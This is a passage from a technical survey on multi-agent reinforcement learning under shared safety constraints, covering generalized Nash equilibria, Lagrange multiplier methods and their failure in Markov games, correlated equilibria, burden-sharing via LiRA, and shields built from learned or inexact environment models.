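Only the equal split gives both agents the same multiplier, which makes it the variational equilibrium. Formally, let M(a) list the rate at which each agent's cost changes with its own action. An allowed joint choice a* is a variational equilibrium if M(a*)·(a − a*) ≥ 0 for every allowed joint choice a. At the equal split, M is (−1, −1) and the product is 1 − a₁ − a₂, which is never negative within the capacity. At (0.8, 0.2), M is (−0.4, −1.6), and a shift to (0.7, 0.3) gives −0.12, so this split is not a variational equilibrium.

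A common multiplier can serve as a penalty on each unit an agent takes. If the penalty is 1 per unit, each agent maximizes 2x − x² − x and takes 0.5, even without knowing the limit. *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints* (Tampubolon and Boche, 2020) cites an analysis showing that variational equilibria, in which agents share a multiplier, may be efficient where other generalized equilibria are arbitrarily inefficient. For example, if agent 1 gained only 0.01x, the split (1, 0) would still be an equilibrium, with a total gain of 0.01. At the variational equilibrium, agent 2 would take 0.995 and the total gain would be about 1.

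Other generalized equilibria can have a lower total cost than the variational equilibrium. *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a test game in which two agents must contribute at least 1 between them, so a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1. Their costs are 1.5a₁² + a₁a₂ and 0.5a₂² − a₁a₂. At the variational equilibrium, agent 2 contributes everything and the total cost is 0.5. The split (0.25, 0.75) is also a generalized equilibrium, and its total cost is 0.375. Agent 1 ignores the fact that its contribution lowers agent 2's cost, and a common multiplier on the constraint does not correct this.

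A social law that caps each agent at 0.5 turns the capacity game into an ordinary game with separate limits. Each agent takes 0.5 whatever the other does, and the total stays within capacity even while the agents are still learning. The equal split of closing speed between two robots works the same way. The caps don't reduce the total gain here because the agents have identical gains. If agent 1 gained 3x − x² instead, the variational equilibrium would give it 0.75 and produce a total gain of 2.125, while the equal caps would produce 2. A designer who fixes caps has to know the gains beforehand, whereas learners can discover the price of capacity.

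### Learning the price of a shared limit

The agents can find the price with a multiplier that rises when they exceed the limit, much as in training under a cost limit. Suppose both agents in the capacity game respond perfectly to the current price, and the price rises by half of any excess. At the starting price of 0, each takes 1 and the total is 2. The next three prices are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the totals are 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The agents approach the equal split, but they exceed the capacity in every round.

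*Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2018) does not require perfect responses. Its agents have no formulas for their own costs, the other agents' costs or the constraint. Each agent draws its action at random around a current average, observes its cost and the value of the constraint, and shifts the average accordingly. A fictitious player adjusts the multiplier on the constraint. A central coordinator can do this, or each agent can run the same calculation if it can measure the constraint violation.

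They prove that the agents converge to a variational equilibrium if the game has a strictly convex potential function. A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own cost whenever that agent alone changes its action. The capacity game has one, the sum of the two agents' costs. The contribution game has none, because a larger contribution by agent 2 raises agent 1's marginal cost, while a larger contribution by agent 1 lowers agent 2's.

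The 2024 paper replaces the potential with strong monotonicity. This condition requires a constant ν > 0 such that, for any two joint actions a and b,

(M(a) − M(b))·(a − b) ≥ ν‖a − b‖².

Roughly, each agent's own action must affect its marginal cost more than the others' actions do. The capacity game meets this condition with ν = 2 and the contribution game with ν = 1. The shared constraints must also be linear. In each round, an agent estimates the slope of its cost by taking the difference between its cost at the random draw and its cost at the average, multiplying it by the distance between the two points and dividing by the variance of the draws.

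With these assumptions, the expected squared distance to the variational equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t^(4/7), where t is the number of rounds. Reducing it tenfold therefore takes about 56 times as many rounds. In games without shared constraints, the best rate for this kind of feedback is 1/t, which means ten times as many. The multiplier causes the slowdown because the game that includes the extra player is no longer strongly monotone. To restore the property, the update adds a small pull toward zero:

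λ ← max(0, λ + γ(g − ελ)).

Here g is the amount by which the agents exceed the limit, γ is the step size and ε is the strength of the pull. The pull moves the solution slightly away from the true equilibrium, so ε has to shrink over time, but if it shrinks too quickly, the multiplier settles too slowly. The width of the random draws can also shrink too quickly, and in one test this kept the agents from making significant progress after about 50 rounds.

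Later papers extend the setting. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) adds limits on each agent's own actions, and *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) covers nonlinear shared constraints.

Tampubolon and Boche let each resource set its own price from its current load, without information about the agents, so the method suits systems that agents often join and leave. The agents observe noisy gradients of their own payoffs. With a suitable step size, their actions almost surely converge to a variational equilibrium. With another step size, the expected constraint violation of the agents' average action after n rounds is at most proportional to (ln n)^(3/2)/√n. This bound shrinks toward zero but permits violations at any finite time.

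None of these multiplier methods keeps the agents within the limit while they learn. In the method with random draws, violations persist even after the averages reach the right values. If the averages lie exactly on a linear limit, about half of the draws violate it, though by smaller amounts as the spread of the draws shrinks.

### Collision probabilities and convexity

The set of allowed joint choices may not be convex when agents randomize, even in simple cases, though convexity is a natural assumption for a shared resource. Suppose two agents enter the doorway with probabilities x₁ and x₂, and the chance of a collision, x₁x₂, must not exceed 0.1. The pairs (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) are both allowed, but the pair halfway between them, (0.55, 0.55), leads to a collision about 30% of the time. Rosen's theorem requires a convex joint set, so it does not apply here, but Debreu's theorem does because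 either agent can always meet the limit by waiting.

With three agents, Debreu's condition fails as well. If two always enter, they collide whatever the third does, so the third has no allowed choice. A theorem by Jordan and Kamgarpour covers this case. It requires the gains and the safety margins to be concave in each agent's own choice when the others' choices are fixed. The collision probability meets this requirement because it is linear in each agent's probability of entering. The theorem also requires that, wherever the agents are exactly at a limit, each can move back inside it by changing only its own choice.

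Most proofs that an equilibrium exists use fixed-point theorems for convex sets. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead show that each connected piece of the allowed set can shrink continuously to a point, with one agent's choice moving at a time, so they can apply an older fixed-point theorem for sets of this kind. In their proof, the agents also give their best responses one at a time, because simultaneous responses could take them outside the allowed set.

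A limit of zero collisions, which is what a shield enforces, does not meet the second condition. If agent 1 enters half the time and agent 2 never does, the collision probability is already zero, so agent 1 cannot lower it. The doorway still has equilibria under this limit, such as (1, 0), but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

### Staying within the limit while learning

For games with a potential function, Jordan and Kamgarpour also give a learning method that never breaks the limit. Each agent takes steps to increase its own gain plus η log(margin), where the margin is the distance to the limit and η is a small constant. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the agents back before they reach the limit. The steps also shrink with the margin, so the agents cannot use it up even when they all move at once.

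In the capacity game, the agents settle at 0.454 each when η = 0.1, leaving about 9% of the capacity unused, and at 0.495 each when η = 0.01. They approach the equal split because the logarithm reduces both agents' incentives to take more capacity by the same amount, η divided by the margin.

The method gets within ε of an equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without a shared constraint. The agents do not communicate, but each needs the exact gradients of its own gain and of the constraint, which real learners have to estimate from noisy data. The agents stayed within the limits throughout both simulations, a cooperative task for two agents and a network with five users and limited link capacities.

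The agents must start from a joint choice strictly inside the limits. Finding one can be hard, since even checking whether two agents choosing independently can meet a set of limits is NP-hard. If the limit on expected collisions is zero, no such starting point exists, because the expected number cannot be negative.

Control barrier functions are another way to keep agents inside the allowed set. Meng, Li and Pavel (2026), in *Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions*, build one into the rule the agents use to adjust their choices. They prove that the agents never leave the allowed set and that they converge exactly to a generalized equilibrium. In one version each agent knows the choices of all the others, and in another it knows only its neighbors' choices. Their only other evidence is from numerical simulations.

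### Why multipliers can fail in Markov games

In a constrained Markov game, each agent chooses a policy, and the limits apply to expected total costs. A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can earn more by switching to a policy that still meets the limits. According to *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024), Altman and Shwartz defined these games in 2000 and gave conditions under which they have equilibria in policies that depend only on the current state.

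Hakami and Dehghan (2014), in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the extra condition for the constrained case, a strong form of Slater's condition. Slater's condition requires that some policy stay strictly within the limits. Alatur and colleagues use a strong version in which every agent can ensure this whatever the others do. The three agents at the doorway would not meet this condition.

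Alatur and colleagues study Markov games with a potential function. If the agents share one reward, the potential is their expected return. The joint policy with the highest potential among those that meet the limits is an equilibrium, because any allowed change that benefited the agent making it would also raise the potential. The obvious way to find this policy is to penalize the cost with a multiplier and let the agents learn as if there were no constraint. With a single learner, strong duality justifies this approach, since the best return under the limit equals the lowest optimal value of the penalized problem over all multipliers.

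Their counterexample has one state and two agents that share a reward. Each agent chooses A or B. The reward is 3 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 2 if they differ. Only the pair (B, B) incurs a cost, which is 1, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. If the agents choose B with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

3 − p − q + 3pq, subject to pq ≤ 0.5.

The best policies have p = q ≈ 0.71 and earn about 3.09.

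With a multiplier λ, the pair (B, B) is worth 4 − λ. Below λ = 1, the best joint policy is always to play (B, B), which has twice the allowed cost. Above λ = 1, it is always to play (A, A), which is safe but earns only 3. At λ = 1, the two are equally good. No value of λ makes choosing B with probability 0.71 the best joint policy. A program that raises λ after violations and lowers it otherwise can therefore alternate between an unsafe policy and an overcautious one.

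The lowest value of the penalized problem is 3.5, not 3.09, so strong duality fails. A single controller of both agents could earn 3.5 by tossing a coin between (A, A) and (B, B), for an expected cost of exactly 0.5. As at the doorway, two agents that randomize separately cannot do this without also producing (A, B) and (B, A). *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that strong duality holds for a team if its set of joint policies is convex and some policy strictly satisfies the limits. Policies in which agents randomize separately do not form a convex set, because a coin toss between two of them need not be a policy of the same kind.

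The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for multiplier methods but does not show that they usually fail. Alatur and colleagues note that earlier studies got good experimental results with multipliers in cooperative games. Gu and colleagues, among others, tested programs with multipliers on simulated robots, and these also kept costs low on some tasks.

### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues avoid the problem by letting one agent change its policy at a time. The agents start from a joint policy that meets the limits. In each round, every agent computes its best policy that keeps expected costs within the limits, holding the other agents' policies fixed. This is a constrained problem for a single learner, for which strong duality holds. Only the agent with the most to gain then switches to its new policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a tolerance ε.

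Every switch raises the potential by more than ε/2, and the potential has an upper bound, so the process ends. For n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, it takes at most 2nH/ε rounds. With two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds. The costs must be within their limits after every switch, because if the solver tolerated small violations, the agents could get stuck in a policy that breaks a limit.

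The result depends on where the agents start. In the counterexample, if both start with A, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay and earn 3. If agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B, agent 1 may move first and choose B half the time, as often as the limit allows. Neither agent can then improve alone, and they again earn 3. Every pair with pq = 0.5 is an equilibrium, just as every full split was in the capacity game. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the equilibrium with the highest potential.

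They also tested it on a 4-by-4 grid, where two agents move from the same corner to the same target. Sharing any other cell costs 1, and the expected cost must stay below 0.1. The agents began with a cost of 0 and ended with a policy under which they collide with probability 0.1. In one solution of the penalized problem, they collide every time.

Agents that do not know how the environment responds to their actions must learn this from samples. If they can query a simulator for any state and action, the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerance. If they can learn only by acting and must keep every policy within the limits while learning, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε⁵, so halving ε requires 32 times as many samples instead of 8. This second case also assumes that each agent can always find a policy that meets the limit with a fixed margin, whatever allowed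 policies the others follow.

Turn-taking requires coordination, which competitors may refuse. Jordan and colleagues let all agents learn at once. Each agent observes the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost signal that is the same for everyone. In each stage, the agents look for a joint policy that improves the potential, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. The penalty makes the problem easier to solve, and the agents solve it with a gradient method that switches between improving the objective and satisfying the constraint.

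Jordan and colleagues prove that this process leads to an approximate equilibrium under certain conditions on the constraint. They illustrate it with a model of a pollution tax and a market for distributed energy. But Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that the agents may break the limit along the way. Taking turns keeps each successive policy within the limits, but it requires coordination, which independent learning does not.

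### A referee with a shared coin

In a correlated equilibrium, agents can base their actions on a shared coin toss, which independent agents cannot do. A referee draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if no agent gains by ignoring its instruction while the others follow theirs. In the counterexample, a referee can toss a coin between (A, A) and (B, B). An agent told to play B knows that the other will also play B, so it earns 4 by obeying and 2 by switching. The agents earn 3.5 on average and exactly meet the cost limit. The agents at the doorway also need a shared signal to mix (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a referee can provide it.

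Hakami and Dehghan designed a method for learning such equilibria when each agent has its own cost limit. Each agent estimates the value of every joint action in every state, shifts its play toward actions it regrets not having taken, and updates a multiplier that accounts for its costs. The three updates run in one loop at different speeds, with play changing fastest and the multiplier slowest. Hakami and Dehghan prove that the agents converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

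The agents do not need a real referee for this, since their responses to each other's past actions create the correlation. But each agent must observe what the others did, and its table grows exponentially with the number of agents. The method converges in the long run, so it does not prevent violations during learning. Jordan and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Chen and others with a notion of correlated equilibrium for general constrained Markov games and a multiplier method that learns it.

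### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Convergence to an equilibrium does not determine who bears the burden of meeting the limit. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other on its way to collect one. Either can yield, but the delay does more harm if the loaded robot waits. If both robots face the same penalty, both may end up waiting.

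Their method, LiRA, keeps one multiplier λ for the shared limit but penalizes agent i by Nλρᵢ per unit of cost, where N is the number of agents and the shares ρᵢ add up to 1. With equal shares, every agent's penalty is λ. In the capacity game, shares of 0.2 and 0.8 produce penalties of 0.4 and 1.6 and lead to the split (0.8, 0.2). In the contribution game, shares of 0.75 and 0.25 move the agents from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75), which reduces the total cost from 0.5 to 0.375 without changing the total contribution. Cao and colleagues prove that, in convex games under certain regularity conditions, each choice of shares selects one equilibrium. The choice can change the sum of the agents' rewards but not the costs at binding limits. Zheng and colleagues divided a joint penalty according to each robot's influence on the violation, whereas LiRA divides it according to what is best for the group's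 total reward.

To choose the shares during training, the program makes several copies of the learners, trains each for a few updates under the proposed shares, and measures the total reward. It adjusts the shares, discards the copies and continues training the originals. This requires extra computation and a simulator that can restart from a saved point.

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with two alternatives, equal shares and a separate multiplier for each agent, on four tasks with 3 to 400 agents. LiRA had the highest average total reward on all four, by up to 29%. In the task where three buildings share a limit on grid electricity, it assigned larger shares to the two buildings that cooled too much. Those buildings then cooled less and became more comfortable, and the district used less electricity. Each method had three training runs on three of the tasks and six on the fourth, so the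 smaller differences are uncertain. The theorem does not cover the neural networks in these experiments.

*Fully Distributed GNE Algorithms for Multi-Robot Placement without Consensus on Multipliers* (2026) also lets multipliers differ between agents and compares them to personalized tariffs on a shared resource. However, these differences enlarge the set of possible outcomes, and *Distributed GNEP Algorithms without Multiplier Sharing and Applications to Multi-Robot Coordination* (2026) observes that leading methods rely on a unique equilibrium.

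When there are several equilibria, agents that aim at different ones can break the limit. If agent 1 in the capacity game plays its part of (0.8, 0.2) and agent 2 plays its part of (0.5, 0.5), they use 1.3 units. The same can happen when an operator combines agents from separate training runs. In the counterexample by Alatur and colleagues, one run might end with p = 0.5 and q = 1, and another with p = 1 and q = 0.5. Both runs meet the cost limit. If the operator combines agent 1 from the second run with agent 2 from the first, both agents always choose B and incur twice the permitted cost. With caps of 0.5 in the capacity game, any agent that obeys its cap can replace any other, because every combination of allowed amounts fits within the capacity.

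## Shields built from learned or inexact models (2022 onward)

A shield depends on what its designer knows about the environment. For example, capping two agents at 0.5 each keeps their total within capacity only if the capacity is at least one unit. Most of the shields described so far use a handwritten model that is either exact or includes a cautious margin. Since 2022, several groups have built shields from models learned from data. The guarantees of these shields depend on which parts of the model might be wrong.

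### Possible outcomes and their probabilities

A shield that must never fail treats the environment as an opponent, so it depends on which outcomes its model includes but not on the probabilities the model assigns them. Including an outcome that never happens only makes the shield somewhat more restrictive, as the gusts did for the cart. If the model leaves out an outcome that can happen, the shield loses its guarantee.

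Suppose a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.001 per step, but the shield's model doesn't include slips. The shield then permits some critical steps, meaning steps that are safe only if the wheels grip. If slips are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 10% over 100 critical steps, 63% over 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and over 99% over 5,000. Training can make critical steps more common, because the shield doesn't block them and the shortest route often runs close to unsafe states.

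Testing is a poor way to find a rare outcome. If a robot's move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of slipping, an engineer who tries it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the slip. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineer needs about 3,000 tries in each state where the robot might behave differently.

### Shields that merge when agents meet

Factored shields, which cover fixed blocks of the map, can make agents wait at the borders. Xiao and colleagues instead give each agent a shield that covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. At each step, the method merges the shields of nearby agents into one that checks their joint action, so one agent can follow another into the cell it is leaving. The merged shield splits when the agents move apart. The method also computes a new shield when a shield expires or an agent tries to leave the area that shield covers.

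Because the program checks only states the agents can reach soon, it works in unbounded spaces, where factored shields failed. But if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield, with the same exponential growth in computation. Xiao and colleagues did not analyze how the computing time grows.

The limited lookahead also weakens the guarantee. With k = 1, a shield checks only the next position, so it would let the cart coast from (2,2) into the lost state (4,2). With k = 2, a newly computed shield would block the move. The lookahead must cover at least the time the agents need to escape danger, which for a car at speed is the time it takes to stop. Xiao and colleagues' proof that every step is safe holds only if each new shield takes over in a state from which safety is still possible, and a short lookahead does not ensure this. In their 2024 paper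 on compositional shields, Brorholt and colleagues conclude that the method does not guarantee safety at all times.

In one set of experiments, Xiao and colleagues gave the program the true dynamics. The agents were particles that had momentum and could brake, and they moved in an unbounded plane. In the "spread" task, they had to reach targets without colliding. In the "adversary" task, three quarters of them had to reach a target and mislead the rest. The table gives average rewards over ten test runs for agents that learned with MADDPG. Agents with merging shields or barrier functions never collided.

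| Task | Agents | Reward with merging shields | Reward with barrier functions | Reward with a collision penalty | Collisions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| Spread | 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| Spread | 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |
| Adversary | 4 | −25 | −23 | −30 | 1.1 |
| Adversary | 8 | −1 | −2 | −5 | 6.8 |
| Adversary | 12 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 43.5 |

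Xiao and colleagues conclude that their shields' advantage over barrier functions grows with the number of agents. The averages fit this, but the largest gap, 9 points, is no bigger than the variation they report between runs. The shields' advantage over the penalty is clearer, mainly because of the difference in collisions.

### A model trained on random moves

In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues withheld the dynamics. The agents first collected 300,000 rollouts by acting at random without a shield. A small neural network learned from this data to predict an agent's next position from its position, velocity and action, and the program computed the shields from these predictions. The guarantee therefore does not cover data collection. Collisions during data collection do no damage in a simulator, but they would on real robots.

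The shielded agents kept a safety rate above 90%, which fell by no more than 5% when the number of agents rose from four to eight. For agents with only a penalty, the rate fell by 10% in one task and 20% in the other. The paper's formula for this rate counts the steps that contain a collision, but the results make sense only if the rate is the share of steps without one. A rate of 90% allows a collision in one step out of ten, while the agents with known dynamics had no collisions.

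The learned model may not be the only reason for the difference, because this experiment also removed the brake, which leaves agents with momentum fewer ways to avoid each other. Xiao and colleagues treat the effect of model errors as out of scope. Their network predicts a single next position, so the model omits any other position the agent might reach. A designer could repair this part of the guarantee by treating every position within the network's largest error as possible, but only if that error bound also held in states that the random moves never reached.

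### Learning from accidents

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build the model while the agent learns its task. Their program records each run as a sequence of moves and observations and arranges the runs in a tree. It merges points that seem to behave alike, producing a machine with far fewer states. It then solves a safety game on this machine to compute a shield, and repeats the process as new data arrive.

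Merging lets the shield block dangerous moves at points where the agent has not yet crashed. If a turn led to a crash at one point on a road and the program has merged that point with another, the shield blocks the turn at both. With little data, the program may merge points that are different, and the shield may then block harmless moves. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the agent's records from both share a long enough sequence of events.

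Their shield also permits actions the agent has never tried. The usual construction would block these actions because they have no recorded outcomes, and the agent could never find out what they do. The shield therefore does not protect against a danger until the agent has met it or something similar, whereas a shield that must never fail has to account for every outcome that has not been ruled out.

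Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned machine covers everything the real system can do. This happens in the limit if the agent eventually tries every available action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state, but they give no bound for any finite amount of data. They also assume that the system is deterministic once the program has observed the moves of both the agent and the environment, so the proof does not cover random slips that the program cannot observe.

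On all seven tasks, with 30 training runs each, the shielded agents had the fewest episodes with undesired events. In a car-racing task, the shield cut such episodes by about 77% compared with ordinary training. In a 5-by-5 grid with another robot that moved at random, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. This was the only task with a second moving robot, and agents trained there with a shield also learned worse policies. They completed 73% of test episodes safely, against 80% for agents trained without one, probably because the shield had blocked useful moves that resembled dangerous ones. In a taxi task, the shield raised that share from 57% to 100%. Training with the shield took up to two and a half hours longer.

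### Learning a separate list for each agent

With several agents, a program that learns which joint actions are safe still has to divide the result into one list per agent. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2025), in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks that do both at once, without a model or a written safety rule. In each state s, agent i has a score Fᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of its actions, and it may choose those that score above 0.5. The program combines the scores into one for the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ):

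F(s, a) = max{D(s, a), min over i of Fᵢ(s, aᵢ)}.

It trains F to be 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. F is always at least as high as the lowest of the agents' scores, so when F is low, at least one agent has a low score for its part of the joint action, and that agent's list leaves that part out.

The extra term D is needed because separate lists usually cannot permit every safe joint action. At the doorway, agent 1 can have a score of 1 for both actions, and agent 2 a score of 1 for waiting and 0 for entering. The smaller score for (0,1) is then 0 although the pair is safe, so D is 1 there to correct this. Without D, training would push agent 2's score for entering up because (0,1) is safe and down because (1,1) is not. If D were unrestricted, the network could fit the data perfectly while permitting each agent only one action, so training also discourages high values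 of D where the agents' own scores are enough.

The program divides each agent's scores by that agent's highest score, so every list contains at least one action. This makes sense only if every state has some safe joint action, as Melcer and colleagues assume. Many grids without momentum meet this condition. A cart that can reach (4,2) does not, so a learner of this kind would have to look more than one step ahead. The agents must also see the full state.

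Because the lists change during training, the policy may come to strongly favor an action that the shield later forbids. Melcer and colleagues saw policies in which the favored action was about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one. When the shield removed such an action, the corrections were large enough to cause numerical errors. They therefore stop training from widening the gap between two logits beyond 20, which limits the ratio between the two actions' probabilities to about 500 million. They also train a forbidden action's logit toward that of the least likely permitted action, whereas an ordinary mask leaves it unchanged.

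In a grid task and a cooking task based on the game Overcooked, the learned shields greatly reduced violations while largely preserving the reward. They don't guarantee safety during training, because the networks learn what is unsafe from the agents' violations. After training, the lists are safe wherever the network has scored the unsafe joint actions correctly, but there is no bound on how often it scores them incorrectly. Learned barrier functions have the same weakness.

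### Risk budgets and estimated probabilities

A bound can account for the amount of data if the designer accepts a small probability of failure. The shield must then track how much risk the agent has already taken. Koenighofer et al. give the example of an agent whose probability of disaster over four steps must not exceed 0.1. At each step, action A is safe and action B leads to disaster with probability 0.1. A shield that looks only forward allows B at every step, because the agent could always choose A from then on. An agent that chooses B all four times has a 34% probability of disaster.

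*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a budget of permitted risk. Each possible next state gets its own budget, which must be at least the smallest risk achievable from there. The average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. In the example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it chooses B, disaster has a budget of 1 and contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the average, which leaves 0 for the other outcome. The agent can therefore choose B once and must then choose A.

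If the probabilities are unknown, their program estimates an interval for each one from samples and computes the average using the worst value in each interval. Suppose the true risk of B is 0.05. After 20 trials with one disaster, a 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.25, so the shield forbids B. After 1,000 trials with 50 disasters, the interval runs from about 0.037 to 0.065, so the shield permits B and leaves a budget of about 0.037. Running these trials is acceptable only in a simulator, because 50 of them end in disaster.

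A shield that uses the plain estimate instead of the interval needs less data but can be badly wrong. If the true risk of B were 0.15, 20 trials would have a 40% chance of producing at most two disasters. The estimate would then be 0.1 or less, and the shield would permit B despite the limit.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits meets the limit, while the agent learns its task and afterwards. They also prove that the shield rules out hardly any policy that is safe for all the values in the intervals. The designer chooses the confidence that all the intervals are right at once, for example 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, the guarantee may fail for as long as the shield is in use, because more runs with the same shield do not correct the model. The guarantee also does not cover the sampling, which tries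 every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

The tests covered two versions each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. Shields built from plain estimates often broke the limit when samples were few. The shields with intervals always stayed within it, but earned less reward until there was more data. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 test episodes and three training runs, too few to detect a violation rate slightly above the limit, so the main support for the method is its proof.

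Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible, because the interval estimated for its probability extends above zero even if the outcome never occurred. The designer must either know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. With such a minimum, the program can rule out all unseen outcomes once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the seen ones add up to more than one minus the minimum.

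This takes many samples. Suppose a robot has 50 cells and five actions, the minimum probability is 0.001, and the overall confidence is 95%. The program then needs about 13,100 samples for each cell and action, or 3.3 million in total, even if every action always has the same result. If the program models two robots together, it needs about 22,500 samples for each of 62,500 combinations of positions and joint actions, or 1.4 billion in total. If the robots do not affect each other's movements, a designer could avoid most of this growth by learning the motion of one robot and combining two copies.

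### Updating the shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the shield improve along with the agent instead of collecting all the data first. They assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. A shield that rules out all failures needs only the possible outcomes, so the estimated probabilities matter only where such a shield would leave the agent no safe action or too few useful ones. In one test case, an aircraft that sometimes fails to follow its instructions must avoid another plane whose altitude changes at random.

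Every 1,000 episodes, the program re-estimates the intervals and recomputes the shield. An action is allowed if, for the worst values in the intervals, the agent could still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any with similar risk. The shield does not count risk already taken, so the 5% limit does not apply to the whole run.

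An agent has wide intervals for actions it has not tried, so a strict shield would block them and the agent would never learn that they are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps in which it explores at random, so safety is not guaranteed during training. When they confined exploration to the permitted actions, the agent failed to find better routes in two of the five environments.

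With the standard settings, the final policies violated the safety rule in 8.3% of episodes in the aircraft task and in less than 5% in the other four, averaged over 100 runs. In the aircraft task, the shield often had no action that met the limit, because predicting another moving plane takes more data than learning where fixed obstacles are. The default method of estimating intervals has no statistical guarantee. A version with a guarantee needs more data, and its estimates sometimes stayed too imprecise.

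The lookahead made a large difference in two environments. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky, higher-reward one, then follows it for 100 steps. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may pull it in. The table shows the final reward and the share of unsafe episodes.

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
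|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent ended up on the same road as an agent with no shield. In the gravity task, an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, so uncertainty about the model reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of safety.

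Each new shield also changes the agent's environment, so the proof that learning converges under a fixed shield no longer applies. In three of the environments, Brorholt and colleagues saw the reward drop after an update and then recover. The effect of updating more often depended on the task. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task. In the gravity task, it fell from 8.2% to zero, but the reward also fell, from 12.92 to −2.32.

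## What a shield assumes about the other agents (2020 to 2026)

Other agents are harder to model than slipping wheels or gusts of wind because they choose their own actions and may still be learning. The designer of one agent's shield has to decide what to assume about the others. At the doorway, two agents must not enter together, so whether agent 1's shield can let agent 1 enter depends on what the designer assumes about agent 2.

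| Assumption about agent 2 | Can agent 1 enter? | What can still cause a collision |
|---|---|---|
| It may do anything | No | Nothing, as long as agent 1 waits |
| It enters at random, 1% of the time | Yes, if the designer accepts a 1% risk | Bad luck, or an agent 2 that enters more often than assumed |
| It will wait, whatever agent 1 does | Yes | Agent 2 breaks its promise |
| It will wait as long as agent 1 keeps a promise of its own | Yes | Either agent breaks its promise |

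The assumptions are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Known probabilities require more detailed knowledge than a promise does, but they don't require agent 2 to cooperate.

### Agents that may do anything

In their 2024 paper on compositional shields, Brorholt and colleagues build a shield for each agent from what that agent can observe. The method keeps the variables the agent sees and treats everything else, including the other agents' actions, as moves by an opponent. It counts an observation as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. Solving the resulting safety game gives a shield that enforces the agent's part of the safety rule even if no other agent has a shield. If every agent has such a shield, together they enforce the whole rule without communicating.

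Their main example is a line of ten cars, in which the front car drives at random and the other nine have shields. Each second, a car gains 2 meters per second, loses 2 or keeps its speed, within a range of −10 (reversing) to 20. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 meters. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

A shield that guards against anything the car ahead may do has to be cautious. Suppose two cars drive at 20 meters per second and the one ahead brakes until it is reversing at full speed. If the follower starts braking one second later, the gap shrinks by 30 meters. At this speed, the shield has to make the follower brake whenever the gap is 30 meters or less, even if the car ahead never slows down.

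This works for the car at the back, but no such shield exists for the cars in the middle. A car may be unable to prevent the car behind from hitting it, even if it can see that car. In the model, a collision brings both cars to a standstill and leaves them out of control, so a car that has been hit can no longer avoid the one ahead.

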